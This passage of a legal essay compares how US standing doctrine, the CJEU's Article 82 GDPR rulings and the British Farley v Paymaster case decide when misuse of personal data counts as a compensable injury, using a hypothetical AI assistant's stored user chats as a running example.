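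Cofone goes further and would make liability central to privacy law. In the introduction to *The Privacy Fallacy*, he describes the fallacy as believing that privacy is valuable in itself while protecting people only against physical and financial consequences. He wants courts to compensate people for intangible privacy harm too, and to ask whether a company's use of data harmed people instead of whether it followed the right procedure. Compensation would depend on the harm to the victim, not on how badly the company behaved. Because these harms are small and widespread, he expects liability to work best through class actions and similar group claims, while regulators deal with wider risks.

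Cofone distrusts procedural rules because, he argues, a company with as much information as Facebook can comply with the law and still discriminate. In one of his examples, Facebook let advertisers hide housing advertisements from people of particular races. After a lawsuit, it removed its "ethnic affinity" filter, but advertisers could still select people who liked the Spanish-language television network Telemundo.

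In another example, users of the website Kiwi Farms harassed Clara Sorrenti, a trans woman. They pooled scraps of public information about her, and once found her hotel by matching the bedsheet pattern in a photograph she had taken to images online. Because the law defined harassment as repeated contact, people who each contacted her only once could avoid liability. Her injury was severe and entirely personal, but it had many small causes. Cofone would hold companies responsible for their part in harms like this.

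Cofone's proposal deals with lawful but harmful uses of data better than a rule based on breaches would. It has more trouble with harm to elections or national security, because it ties compensation to the harm a victim suffers, and these harms may have no individual victim. It would also have courts look at context and social values to decide which losses of privacy are harmful. Judges could easily disagree, and companies would struggle to predict what they might owe.

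### Replies in favour of private claims

Supporters of private claims can answer that a data tax protects nobody until a legislature passes one. Bambauer notes that the United States has repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law. Where regulators are weak, private lawsuits may be the only way to make a company pay. Damages can also deter a company even if they do not reach everyone it harmed. This deterrent effect does not show, however, that each claimant has lost as much as the award.

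China's experience is a warning against relying too heavily on private claims. Yang and Yan report that Chinese courts have dismissed many data-protection cases because the data were not private enough, or because claimants could not prove fault and causation. Many people in China still see civil lawsuits as the main way to enforce the country's newer Personal Information Protection Law. Yang and Yan think this focus has drawn attention away from enforcement by public authorities and from the government's own use of data.

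A court could also take away the company's profit. In the worked example, the company pays 72 cents for information worth $1.50 to it. If its use of the data is unlawful, ordering it to hand over the 78-cent profit would remove its reason for buying the data, and the court would not need to know how much either person valued privacy. The money would not have to go to the two sellers, whose combined loss after payment is $1.28. A court or legislature could spend it on something that helps everyone affected. But this remedy would do little where the company's profit is small and the damage to society is large, as may have been the case with Strava's map.

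Claims on behalf of a group fit collective harm better than individual claims do. Van der Sloot points out that environmental law sometimes lets people sue over damage to the environment itself, without showing that it made them ill. The European Convention on Human Rights originally put more weight on general interests, and it allowed groups and other states to complain about a government's conduct. States have brought only about twenty cases, compared with tens of thousands of complaints from individuals. An organisation set up to protect privacy would have more reason to sue than states do, if the law let it.

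Anyone bringing a group claim over the AI assistant would still have to define the group. The company has records of the 20 million users, but their chats also describe friends, patients, colleagues and former partners who may never have used the assistant. Some of these people have lost more than the users, because they did not choose to tell the company anything. An order to delete the chats would protect these people without anyone having to identify them. To pay them damages, the company would first have to search the same private chats for their names.

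## Who decides what counts as an injury: legislatures and courts in the United States

A legislature could settle much of this argument by letting people sue over misused data without proving harm, and the US Congress has passed several laws that do so. But federal courts now decide for themselves whether a claimant has a real injury, and they dismiss some claims even when a statute gives the claimant the right to sue.

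In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the case over leaked Social Security numbers, the Supreme Court accepted that the lead claimant's distress was enough for standing. He lost only because of how the Court read the Privacy Act, and Congress could have given him the $1,000 minimum award by rewording the Act. The Court has since read the Constitution as requiring a concrete injury, and Congress cannot remove that requirement by statute.

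### How "injury in fact" became a requirement

Louis Brandeis, who helped to found American privacy law with his 1890 article, also helped to create standing, the doctrine that now blocks many privacy claims. As a Supreme Court justice, he wrote the 1922 opinion that rejected a citizen's challenge to the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote. A year later the Court dismissed a taxpayer's challenge to a law that funded health care for mothers and babies, because she had suffered no "direct injury". DeLuca (2018), in *The Hunt for Privacy Harms After Spokeo*, explains that modern standing began as a way to make it harder for judges to overturn laws that elected politicians had passed.

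The phrase "injury in fact" entered the case law in 1970, in a suit by companies that sold data-processing services. At first it helped claimants, who could already sue over violations of their legal rights and could now sue over other kinds of harm too. But the Supreme Court gradually began to require injury in fact from every claimant. Congress had allowed "any person" to sue over breaches of the Endangered Species Act, but in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Court still required environmental groups to show a concrete injury of their own.

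The groups in *Lujan* sued the government over a duty it owed to the whole public. A credit agency's duty to keep accurate records about a particular person looks more like a private matter between the two. Until 2016 it was unclear whether a person suing over a breach of that duty had to show any further injury.

### Spokeo and the wrong zip code

Thomas Robins found a profile of himself on Spokeo, a website that gathers information about people from many databases. The profile described him as a married father in his fifties with a job, a graduate degree and plenty of money. Robins said all of this was wrong. He was out of work, and he argued that the profile made him look overqualified, expensive to hire and unlikely to move for a job. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of himself and others in the same position.

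The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, let the case go ahead because Robins was complaining about his own rights and information. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to two that this addressed only one of two requirements. An injury must be particularized, meaning that it affects the claimant personally, and concrete, meaning that it actually exists.

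In the Court's view, judges deciding whether an intangible injury is concrete should consider Congress's judgment and whether the injury closely resembles a harm that English or American courts have traditionally let people sue over. But a claimant cannot rely on "a bare procedural violation, divorced from any concrete harm". Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of an agency that reports someone's zip code wrongly, and found it hard to imagine how that could harm anyone.

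The Supreme Court did not decide whether Robins's own injury was concrete. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the threat to his job prospects clearly made it so. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, that court ruled for him, holding that spreading false information in a consumer report can itself be a concrete harm (*Standing and Privacy Harms*).

Lower courts had trouble applying the opinion. Under it, the breach of a procedural right could sometimes count as an injury without any additional harm, and a risk of real harm could also count. But a statutory right to sue did not automatically give anyone standing.

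### TransUnion and the search for an old analogue

Five years later, in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court made the main test whether a harm resembled one that American courts had traditionally recognized. A jury had awarded more than $60 million to 8,185 people whose files carried terrorist-list alerts, and the Ninth Circuit had cut this to about $40 million. The Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had standing to sue over its careless checks.

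Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked whether each group's injury had a close analogue in history or in the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. For the 1,853, he found one in defamation. TransUnion objected that its reports were not literally false, since they called each person only a "potential match". Kavanaugh replied that the analogue did not have to be exact, and that being labeled a "potential terrorist" causes much the same harm as being labeled a "terrorist".

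The comparison failed for the other 6,332 people because defamation requires publication, and no business had received their reports. These people argued that TransUnion's employees, and the companies that printed and posted its letters, had handled the alerts. The Court held that they had raised this argument too late, and added that many American courts had not traditionally treated disclosures inside a company as publication.

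These people also argued that TransUnion might have sent the alerts at any time. The Court answered that a serious risk of harm can justify an order to prevent the harm, but can justify damages only if the risk itself has caused a separate harm. If disclosure was likely enough, someone with a false alert could therefore ask a judge to make TransUnion remove it, but could not collect money just for having been at risk.

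Part of the problem was a lack of proof. The two sides had agreed on how many reports TransUnion sent during seven months of 2011, but the class sought damages for 46 months. At the same rate, TransUnion would have sent false alerts about roughly four-fifths of the class over the full period. The true share was probably lower, because class members had all asked for their files during those seven months, and people tend to do so when they are about to apply for credit. Kavanaugh called it a serious argument that more reports had gone out, but said the class's lawyers could have contacted members and tried to prove it.

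The class also complained about how TransUnion responded when people asked for their credit files. It sent copies that left out the terrorist-list alert and mentioned the possible match in a separate letter, without the summary of legal rights that the law requires. The federal government argued that people suffer an "informational injury" when they do not receive information the law entitles them to. The majority treated the problem as one of format and held that only Ramirez could sue over it, because the class had no evidence that anyone else had opened the letters.

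### Thomas's private rights

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent, which the Court's three liberal justices joined. He distinguished individual rights from duties owed to the whole community. People could sue over a violation of an individual right, such as trespass, without proving loss. A villager suing over a breach of a community duty, such as a neighbour overgrazing the common land, had to show some damage. Thomas thought TransUnion had violated individual rights, since each of its duties concerned a particular person's file.

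He found support in an 1813 patent case. A man who had built a machine without the inventor's permission argued that merely making it had caused no loss. Justice Joseph Story rejected the argument, writing that "every violation of a right imports some damage". Patent rights came from statutes, not the common law, so the case suggests that early judges applied the principle beyond common-law wrongs such as trespass.

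Thomas also thought the class met the majority's own test. TransUnion had sent false alerts about nearly a quarter of the class in seven months, and he asked what percentage would be enough if a quarter was not. TransUnion charged businesses extra for the alerts and admitted that a business could sue if it ordered one and did not receive it. Thomas saw no reason to treat consumers differently when TransUnion withheld the same information from them. The comparison is imperfect, because a business that paid for a missing alert has an ordinary financial loss.

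Justice Elena Kagan joined Thomas's dissent but disagreed with part of it. She accepted that the Constitution requires a concrete injury, though she expected her approach to give the same result as Thomas's in almost every case (Howe, 2021, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*).

Thomas's distinction suits the view of privacy as individual choice much better than the view of it as a social value. Congress could give each user of an AI assistant a personal right over their chats, and under Thomas's rule any user could enforce it without proving harm. But someone who sues because surveillance weakens democracy is complaining about a harm to everyone, and would need a further injury under both Thomas's rule and Kavanaugh's.

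### Mouse movements on a pet-supplies website

*Popa*, the suit over recordings of visits to a pet-supplies website, shows how the historical test works for online tracking. The website used a Microsoft program called Clarity, which recorded more than thirty categories of information, including visitors' mouse movements, how far they scrolled, what they typed, and their device, browser and country. The shop could then watch a video reconstruction of a visit and see which parts of a page attracted attention. Clarity could also hide some of what visitors typed, and in the example Ashley Popa gave the court, it had hidden the street number and zip code of a delivery address.

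In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Popa sued for intrusion upon seclusion and under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, which lets people sue anyone who unlawfully intercepts their communications. The Ninth Circuit compared her experience with two of the four privacy torts, intrusion upon seclusion and public disclosure of private facts, both of which require something highly offensive. Its example of intrusion was someone who rents a room next door and spends two weeks photographing a neighbour's bedroom through a telescope. Its example of disclosure was a photograph of a woman nursing her child, published without her consent.

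Popa could point to nothing comparable. At most, the software had collected her street name and her preferences in pet products. Judge Jed Rakoff compared the recording to a shop assistant watching customers to find out which aisles are popular.

Popa argued more broadly that the common law had always protected privacy and that Pennsylvania's legislature had written this protection into a statute, so anyone whose rights under the statute had been violated would have standing. The court answered that "there existed no free-roaming privacy right at common law", only four separate torts that protected people from particular harms.

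In *Ninth Circuit Dismisses "Session Replay" Lawsuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman agrees with the result but not with the comparison to a shop. A shop assistant is unlikely to record what a shopper says to other people, but session replay software can record what visitors type. Digital records also create risks of interception and theft. The court suggested that tracking might be offensive if it captured sensitive medical or financial information. Goldman still expects most suits over such software to fail in the Ninth Circuit, because claimants will rarely have evidence of a further harm, such as identity theft, when they file.

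Whether the software caused an injury depends largely on what it is compared to. If it is like a shop assistant, it did nothing that shoppers don't put up with every day. Pennsylvania's legislature had chosen to treat it like a wiretap, and under that comparison the listening itself matters, even when the conversation is about something as ordinary as dog food.

### Matching each element or the kind of harm

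Federal appeals courts agree that they must look for an analogue to the claimant's harm but disagree about how closely it must match. The Ninth Circuit contrasts *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection* (2022), in which the Eleventh Circuit checked whether the harm satisfied every element of an old tort, with *Barclift v. Keystone Credit Services* (2024), in which the Third Circuit asked only whether the harm was of the same kind as the harm that tort addresses.

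*Hunstein* and *Barclift* both concerned debt collectors that had passed people's details to an outside mailing company, and both claimants lost. In *Hunstein*, the details had not reached the public, as the tort of public disclosure of private facts requires. In *Barclift*, the court reasoned that this tort protects people from humiliation, which is unlikely if the information stays private.

The tests can still lead to different results. Suppose a clinic's software company tells a patient's employer about her illness, in breach of a privacy statute. If she relied on the tort of public disclosure of private facts, she would fail the Eleventh Circuit's test, because telling one person is not publicity. But she may feel just as humiliated as if the news had appeared in a local paper, so she would have a good argument under the Third Circuit's test.

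The Ninth Circuit did not have to choose between the tests because Popa would have lost under either. In *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, Jim Dempsey interprets *Popa* and another recent decision as taking a slightly more restrictive approach than some other circuits.

Users of the AI assistant would have trouble arguing public disclosure under either test if their chats had stayed inside the company. Intrusion would be a better argument, although the company could reply that users had typed the chats into its own product. A court that followed *Popa* might not treat all 20 million users as having the same injury, because a user who confided an illness has a stronger case than one who asked for pasta recipes. Someone would have to look through the chats to separate the stronger claims from the weaker ones.

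### Dismissals since Popa and earlier rulings for claimants

Federal judges in California soon applied *Popa* to other websites. In October 2025, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, a court dismissed an amended complaint against the news site Politico over the collection of visitors' device and browser types and "device fingerprints". In April 2026 another court dismissed a similar suit against USA Today. According to Thea McCullough, a lawyer who represents companies in privacy cases, the claimants also argued that the site had profited unfairly from their data. The court rejected this argument because they had no protected privacy interest in the data, but it allowed them to file a new complaint.

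Visitors to Crypto.com sued its operator, saying that the site let other companies track them even though they had rejected cookies. If privacy means control, so that ignoring someone's choice is an injury, these visitors have a better claim than Popa. But a judge dismissed the case, at least for now, because the information was not sensitive enough, according to Law360's *Crypto.com Beats Website Users' Tracking Suit, For Now*.

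These three cases do not show how often such suits fail. Two of the accounts come from lawyers who defend companies, and they have more reason to publicise dismissals than cases their clients lose.

Earlier Ninth Circuit rulings had been much more favorable to claimants. In a 2017 case against the sports broadcaster ESPN, the court held that every unlawful disclosure of what an identifiable person had watched harmed the interests that the video-privacy law protects. In 2020 it allowed Facebook users to sue the company for tracking them on other websites after they logged out. It accepted that this could harm their "interest in controlling their personal information", which comes close to treating loss of control as an injury in itself.

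In *Jones v. Ford* (2023), decided after *TransUnion*, car owners complained that their vehicles copied and permanently stored all the text messages and call logs from any phone they connected. The Ninth Circuit found that they had standing, but they lost because the Washington State law they relied on has its own injury requirement.

In *Popa*, the Ninth Circuit did not overrule any of these decisions. It said that they depended on their specific facts and that *TransUnion* did not support their broader statements about privacy. It also hinted that it might now decide the ESPN case differently. So claimants can still cite these rulings if a company has copied their messages or tracked them across the internet, but the rulings are of little use to someone whose only complaint is about a browser type.

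### Judicial restraint or judicial power

The best argument for the Court's position is that a constitutional limit means little if Congress can lift it at will. Kavanaugh imagined a law that gave every American a right to clean air and let them collect $100 from any business that broke a pollution law anywhere in the country. If a statutory right were enough, anyone could sue. He also argued that judges should not take Congress's word that someone has been injured, since they do not take its word that a law respects free speech.

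This supports some limit on Congress, but the limit need not come from the history of torts, because Thomas's rule would also stop such a suit. Kavanaugh objected that Congress could evade that rule by describing a public duty as one owed to each individual, but judges could look past that wording.

In *Standing and Privacy Harms*, Solove and Citron accuse the Supreme Court of taking power from Congress in the name of judicial restraint. Standing is supposed to keep judges out of politics, but they argue that it now lets judges remove parts of laws they dislike. The charge has some force, because a doctrine that once protected statutes from judges has stopped people from suing under a federal statute. A political motive is harder to establish, since Justice Thomas, one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote the main dissent.

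Solove and Citron also complain that the Court never explains how close an analogue has to be, and they point out that the common law has always changed. A judge applying the historical test to a privacy statute in 1900 would have found no privacy tort to compare it with, because courts had not yet recognised one. The torts that the Court now calls traditional exist because earlier judges went beyond the categories they had inherited.

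Another of their objections is weaker. They ask why the Court required disclosure to a third party in *TransUnion* when intrusion upon seclusion does not require it. Probably this is because intruders do wrong by obtaining information, whereas the main complaint against TransUnion was that its files were misleading. That complaint is closer to defamation, which requires publication.

DeLuca, writing before *TransUnion*, hoped that comparing new harms with historical ones would make judges think harder about what privacy protects, a question they had long neglected. DeLuca wanted them to accept a claim that touched several recognised privacy interests even if it matched no single tort. *TransUnion* leaves some room for this, because the Court offered its list of traditional harms only as examples, but *Popa* leaves less, because it requires a comparison with a specific tort.

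The separation-of-powers argument also applies poorly to *Popa*. Kavanaugh worried that Congress would give private lawyers the president's power to enforce federal law, but Popa sued under a Pennsylvania statute, so Congress had not given any of that power away. The limit on the kinds of disputes that federal courts may hear still applies, but it does not stop Pennsylvania from creating the right or its own courts from enforcing it.

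### Taking the claim to a state court

State courts set their own rules on standing. A federal dismissal for lack of standing does not decide whether the company broke the law, so a claimant can usually refile in state court if the deadline has not passed. This applies to claims under state laws, such as Pennsylvania's, and some claims under federal laws, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Thomas noted in his *TransUnion* dissent that the ruling might leave state courts as the only place to bring some of these cases.

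Companies often prefer federal court for large class actions, and federal law lets them move many such cases there. But a company that moves a case has to show that the federal court can hear it, which requires that someone suffered an injury. If the company persuades the judge that nobody did, the case normally goes back to state court. A company may therefore have to give up either federal court or one of its best defences.

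The federal rule is therefore less of a barrier than it first appears, but people's rights depend more on where they sue. A state can require an injury in a statute, as Washington did in the law behind *Jones*, or in its general rules on who may sue. *Standing and Privacy Harms* warns that federal ideas about standing tend to influence state judges who are free to ignore them. If the 6,332 people whose alerts were not sent had sued in time in a state without such a general rule, they would still have had to prove that TransUnion wilfully broke the law, but not that anyone else had read their files.

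## Whether loss of control is itself damage: European and British law

Under European law, the people whose alerts TransUnion never sent would not have needed to show a concrete injury to sue. The GDPR lets anyone who believes a company has misused their data go to court, and Article 82 gives "any person" who has suffered "material or non-material damage" from a breach of the regulation the right to compensation. European judges therefore consider harm mainly when deciding whether to award compensation, and the result often depends on what "damage" means.

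National courts hear these claims and can refer questions about the meaning of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Its answers bind the courts of every member state, but the national court decides the facts and the outcome. The GDPR neither defines "damage" nor leaves its meaning to national law, so the CJEU has defined it case by case.

### Breach, damage and a causal link

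The basic rule comes from the CJEU's May 2023 ruling on the Austrian postal service, which had guessed people's political leanings. The postal service had not shared its guess about the claimant with anyone, but he said it had caused him great upset, a loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. According to the CJEU's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a claimant must establish a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. The judges did not adopt the Advocate General's proposal to exclude mere upset. They found no threshold of seriousness in the GDPR and thought adding one would conflict with its broad idea of damage.

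They also worried that different courts would set the threshold at different levels. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the GDPR has no rules for calculating compensation and the CJEU left the amount to national law. Even if two courts must both accept the same slight injury, one could award €10 for it and the other €1,000. National rules only have to treat claims under EU law at least as favourably as similar domestic claims and not make them practically impossible to bring.

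In December 2023 the CJEU applied the rule to Ummendorf, a German municipality that had posted a council meeting agenda online with the claimants' names and addresses. The court repeated that even minimal damage counts, but said that claimants must show they suffered damage distinct from the breach itself. In *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages*, Arpalı (2026) sees the remaining challenge as finding a workable way to distinguish such damage from ordinary inconvenience.

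### When a fear is well founded

Many claimants say they are afraid of what strangers might do with their data. Lord Justice Warby (2025), in *Farley v Paymaster*, the British case over misaddressed pension letters, describes two leading European rulings on such fears. In one, a cyberattack on Bulgaria's revenue agency put the personal data of six million people on the internet. One woman among them feared that someone might misuse her data, or blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The CJEU held that fear of misuse can be damage in itself, but that the national court must check whether the fear is "well founded" in the circumstances and for that person.

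The other ruling concerned a customer of the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn. Staff mistakenly gave the appliance he had bought, and papers showing his address, employer, income and bank details, to another customer who had jumped the queue. He got the papers back within half an hour, and the other customer had not noticed them. The man still feared that someone could have copied them. The CJEU held that a "purely hypothetical risk" of misuse could not justify compensation when no outsider had become aware of the data.

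This test is easier to meet than the one some American courts have applied to stolen data, which required fraud to be "certainly impending". It is closer to Solove and Citron's proposal to ask whether a reasonable person would be anxious. It also excludes different people than a threshold of seriousness would. Someone who worries for an afternoon after hackers publish their bank details can recover something because they had good reason to worry, while someone who loses months of sleep over a document that came back unread may recover nothing, despite suffering much more.

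### A salary message to the wrong person

The CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025) deals with other unpleasant feelings. A man had applied for a job at a German bank through an online professional network. A bank employee wrote that the bank could not meet his salary expectations and offered different pay, but she sent the message to one of his former colleagues. The colleague forwarded it to him and asked whether he was looking for work. The man worried that the news would reach past or future employers and help a rival for another job, and he felt humiliated that someone else knew his negotiations had failed.

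A court in Darmstadt awarded him €1,000. The appeal court in Frankfurt reversed the award, finding no evidence of specific harm and holding that humiliation could not be non-material damage. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, then asked whether annoyance, worry and similar feelings could count, given that they are part of the "general risk of life".

In September 2025 the CJEU ruled that such feelings could count as damage. The claimant must show that he has these feelings, "with their negative consequences", because of the breach. The ruling therefore excludes everyday annoyance by requiring causation, not by setting a minimum level of suffering. It leaves national courts to decide what evidence of a feeling is enough, which matters a great deal because the claimant is usually the only witness.

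The CJEU also held that compensation under Article 82 has no punitive or deterrent purpose. A company can escape liability by proving that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage, but once it is liable, the seriousness of its fault does not affect the amount. A bank that sent such messages out of spite would owe the same as one that sent them by accident, if the applicant suffered equally. A court that orders the bank not to repeat the mistake cannot reduce the compensation on that ground, because the order does not compensate for harm that has already happened.

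But full compensation can be very small. If the damage is not serious, a court may award a minimal sum, or an apology may be enough if national law allows it. A company may therefore owe almost nothing on a claim but still have to pay lawyers to answer it.

### The optician and the newsletter subscriber

The CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC*, decided on 19 March 2026, deals with claimants who go looking for a breach. In March 2023 a man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany. Thirteen days later, exercising his right under the GDPR, he asked for access to the data it held about him. The optician refused, calling the request abusive, and the man demanded at least €1,000. The optician asked a local court to declare that it owed him nothing. It cited reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters as evidence that he regularly subscribed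 to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation.

The GDPR lets companies refuse "excessive" requests. The CJEU held that even a person's first request to a company can be excessive, but only if the company proves that the person made it with an abusive intention, such as creating the conditions for a compensation claim. The local court should consider whether the person had to provide their data, why they did so, how soon they asked for access and how they behaved. A history of claims against other companies can count against the person if other evidence supports it.

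The CJEU then held that people can claim compensation for a wrongful refusal of access, even though a refusal is not itself a use of their data. Damage can include loss of control over data, or uncertainty about whether a company has processed the data. But a man who hands over his data to create a claim for compensation cannot recover for any loss of control or uncertainty, because his own decision caused it. The court in Arnsberg still had to decide whether this man had done so.

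Citron and Solove, who defended the woman with thirty-five phones, would probably object to part of this reasoning. Under Article 82, helping to enforce the law does not entitle someone to compensation if they have suffered no damage. The limit on abusive claims is still narrow, because the company must prove the claimant's intention and cannot rely only on how often that person sues.

Together, these rulings require a claimant to prove that:

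- the company or public body broke the GDPR;
- the claimant actually suffered damage, however small, that was different from the breach itself;
- the breach caused that damage, and the claimant's own conduct was not its determining cause.

Loss of control can be damage even if nobody has misused the data, and so can uncertainty about processing or feelings such as fear and annoyance. A national court cannot require damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but if the claimant fears future misuse, the court must check that the fear is well founded.

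### Is loss of control damage or only a cause of it?

The rule leaves open what claimants must prove if they have lost control of their data but do not say they were afraid or upset. Proving the loss of control is enough if that loss is itself damage, but if it is only a possible cause of damage, they must also prove a further effect.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held on 18 November 2024, in a case about Facebook, that even a brief loss of control over personal data can be damage, without misuse of the data or any other noticeable consequence. Strangers had entered large numbers of possible phone numbers into Facebook's friend-finding tool, and Facebook had matched many of them to users' profiles. In 2021 data on about 533 million users appeared online. One of these users sued for at least €1,000. The appeal court in Cologne rejected his claim because he had not shown enough harm,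 but the Federal Court disagreed.

It sent the case back to Cologne and indicated that about €100 could be appropriate for the loss of control alone. Judges could consider how sensitive the data were, who had received them, how long the loss had lasted and whether the person could regain control, for example by changing a phone number. A claimant who proved greater psychological effects could receive more. The figure of €100 was guidance for that case, and the court did not fix a tariff for every breach. For people whose data strangers have taken, the two views lead to different results:

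| Affected person | Loss of control is damage | Loss of control is only a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably fears fraud | Can recover | Can recover |
| Is annoyed but not afraid | Can recover | Can recover if they prove the annoyance |
| Knows and does not mind | Can recover | Cannot recover |
| Never finds out | Has a claim without knowing it | Has no claim |

The Federal Court defended its view in November 2025 (VI ZR 396/24). A French music-streaming service had used a contractor to process its users' data. The contractor did not delete all its copies when the work ended, and someone later stole some of the data, including names and email addresses, and offered it for sale on the dark web. The lower courts found that the user who sued had suffered no compensable harm.

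Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, explain how the Federal Court dealt with inconsistent wording in the CJEU's rulings. In some rulings the CJEU wrote that loss of control can "cause" damage, which suggests that the damage is something else, and in others that it can "constitute" damage. The wording also varies between language versions. The Federal Court relied partly on the CJEU's statement that claimants need not prove "additional tangible negative consequences". It reasoned that if loss of control were only a cause, the damage would have to lie somewhere between the loss of control and those consequences, and it was unclear what that could be.

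The missing step could be a feeling, such as fear or annoyance. These feelings are not tangible, and in *Quirin Privatbank* the CJEU described them as "caused by a loss of control". The Federal Court had a better argument in the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory statements that come before its rules. Recital 85 lists "loss of control over their personal data" among the types of damage that a breach can cause, alongside identity theft and financial loss. Recital 146 calls for a broad interpretation of damage.

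Allnutt and Becker agree with the Federal Court and read *Brillen Rottler* as supporting its position. But in that case the CJEU held that damage includes loss of control "provided that" the person "actually suffered such damage", and it did not explain what suffering a loss of control involves. A court in Erfurt had asked the CJEU directly whether a mere, brief loss of control is damage, but the request was confirmed as withdrawn in February 2026. The November 2025 case did not settle the question either, because someone had already misused the data and the claimant said this worried him.

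After a breach, companies often argue that a user whose details may already have been stolen in an earlier attack had no control left to lose. The Federal Court rejected this argument in that case, holding that each new theft makes the loss of control worse and increases the risk of misuse. An earlier theft could therefore reduce compensation but not defeat the claim.

### Three advertising letters

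In March 2026, a German appeal court took a narrower view of when people lose control of their data. A customer had told a database company to stop using his data for advertising, except for four newsletters. An employee failed to record the objection, and the customer received three advertising letters by post. According to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim* (2026), the court accepted that even a temporary loss of control can be damage but found that the customer had not proved he lost control.

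His name, professional title and business address were already on his own website and in the official register of lawyers. He also said he did not fear misuse by the printing company or the postal service. In the court's view, people typically lose control in this sense when their data reach the internet or outsiders who might pass them on. A breach that stays between a company and its customer is not enough. Freshfields, which wrote its account for companies defending such claims, calls these arguments "welcome".

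If privacy means deciding who may use information about oneself, the man had a good complaint, because he had made a clear decision about advertising and the company had ignored it. The appeal court, however, was protecting something closer to confidentiality. Allnutt and Becker also think claimants will arguably have to show that a third party has accessed the data. On this reading, the maker of the AI assistant could argue that nobody had lost control, because the users' chats never left its systems. That argument would be weaker if the assistant could repeat parts of the chats to strangers.

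That reading is hard to reconcile with some of the CJEU's rulings. The Austrian postal service had not disclosed its guess to anyone, but the CJEU did not treat this as a reason to dismiss the claim. In *Brillen Rottler* it accepted that a person may suffer damage from not knowing whether a company has processed their data, which can happen without any third party being involved. The users could also rely on anger or worry about the training itself, if they could prove that the breach had caused those feelings.

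### 432 police officers and their pension statements

The British case of *Farley v Paymaster* concerned annual pension statements that Paymaster, which trades as Equiniti, sent to members of the Sussex Police scheme in August 2019. The force had supplied current addresses, but because of a computer error, statements for more than 750 people went to old ones. Each statement contained a date of birth, a national insurance number, and details of the person's salary, police service and pension. The envelope had a return address, and its window showed the addressee's name and the words "Private and Confidential".

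About 102 statements came back unopened, and around 60 officers retrieved their own. Nobody knows what happened to most of the others. Sussex Police told the officers that the risk of harm was low. Equiniti offered to pay for a fraud-protection service, and 37 people accepted. The Information Commissioner, the British data-protection regulator, decided to take no further action.

In 2021, 474 current and former officers sued. Many feared identity theft, or that criminals would get their details. One was worried because his old address belonged to the parents of a former partner he had quarrelled with about money. Others described their reactions as "mild" or "temporary", and 34 said they had not suffered distress. Another 42 of the officers in the later appeal said the breach had worsened a medical condition. By the time of the first hearing, the officers' lawyers were asking for £1,250 per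 claimant.

In February 2024 the High Court dismissed all but fourteen of the claims without a trial. Mr Justice Nicklin held that an officer needed a real prospect of proving that someone else had opened and read the statement. Without that, the mistake was only "a near miss". He compared the officers to a pedestrian nearly hit by a lorry, who cannot recover damages even for severe distress.

The 432 officers with failed claims appealed, and the Court of Appeal ruled for them on 22 August 2025. Warby held, and the other two judges agreed, that a company can break data-protection law even if no outsider sees the data. The GDPR's rules cover recording, storing and altering data, and Equiniti admitted it had done all of these. Equiniti did not defend the High Court's reasoning and instead argued that the claims were unbelievable, too trivial or an abuse of the courts.

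Equiniti's lawyer called it "simply unreal" that police officers, who are used to danger, would be distressed by a misdirected pension forecast. He also pointed out that many of the claims used identical phrases. Some 82 officers, for example, said they were "baffled and frustrated". Warby thought lawyers had probably drafted these phrases, but he would not reject hundreds of signed statements without hearing from the signatories. He also held that claimants did not have to call their feelings "distress", because the GDPR does not limit non-material damage to distress.

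Equiniti then asked for a threshold of seriousness. British courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings made since the Brexit transition period ended in December 2020. Warby saw some attraction in the Advocate General's view that mere displeasure should not count, and he noted that the English claim for misuse of private information has such a threshold. But he thought judges needed a good legal reason to read the same words differently from the rest of Europe, particularly as Parliament had kept them in the UK's own version of the GDPR. He found the CJEU's reasoning "logical and sufficient".

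### A reason to fear that someone opened the letter

The officers had still not won, because Warby held that a claimant can recover only for a fear that was objectively reasonable, given what the claimant knew or should have known when the fear arose. Each officer therefore needed a reasonable basis for fearing both that someone would open the envelope and read the statement and that this would lead to identity theft or some other specific harm.

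Knowing only that the statement had gone to an old address was not enough. Most people who receive a private letter for somebody else return it, keep it or throw it away. There was evidence of an opened envelope in only fourteen of about 450 cases, and in twelve of those a relative or colleague had opened it. Few former homes of police officers are likely to have criminals living in them, and nearly six years later nobody had found any misuse. Only about 5% of those affected accepted the free fraud protection, which also suggested that most were not very worried. But these facts do not decide every claim, because later events cannot show that an earlier fear was unreasonable.

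The officer whose letter went to his former partner's parents seems to have a better case than most, since he could explain who might read it and why they might use it against him. Warby did not decide any of the claims. The officers' individual statements ran to 2,696 pages, and he sent the case back to the High Court so that a judge could arrange for someone to examine them one by one. The claims for psychiatric injury depend on the same test, so an officer whose fear was unreasonable would receive no compensation even if it caused a serious illness.

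Warby held that the officers had not properly included annoyance at Equiniti's carelessness in their claim, and suggested that fleeting irritation might not be damage at all. Less than two weeks later, the CJEU accepted in *Quirin Privatbank* that annoyance can be damage. The two positions are compatible only if very brief annoyance is too slight to count, which looks a lot like a threshold of seriousness.

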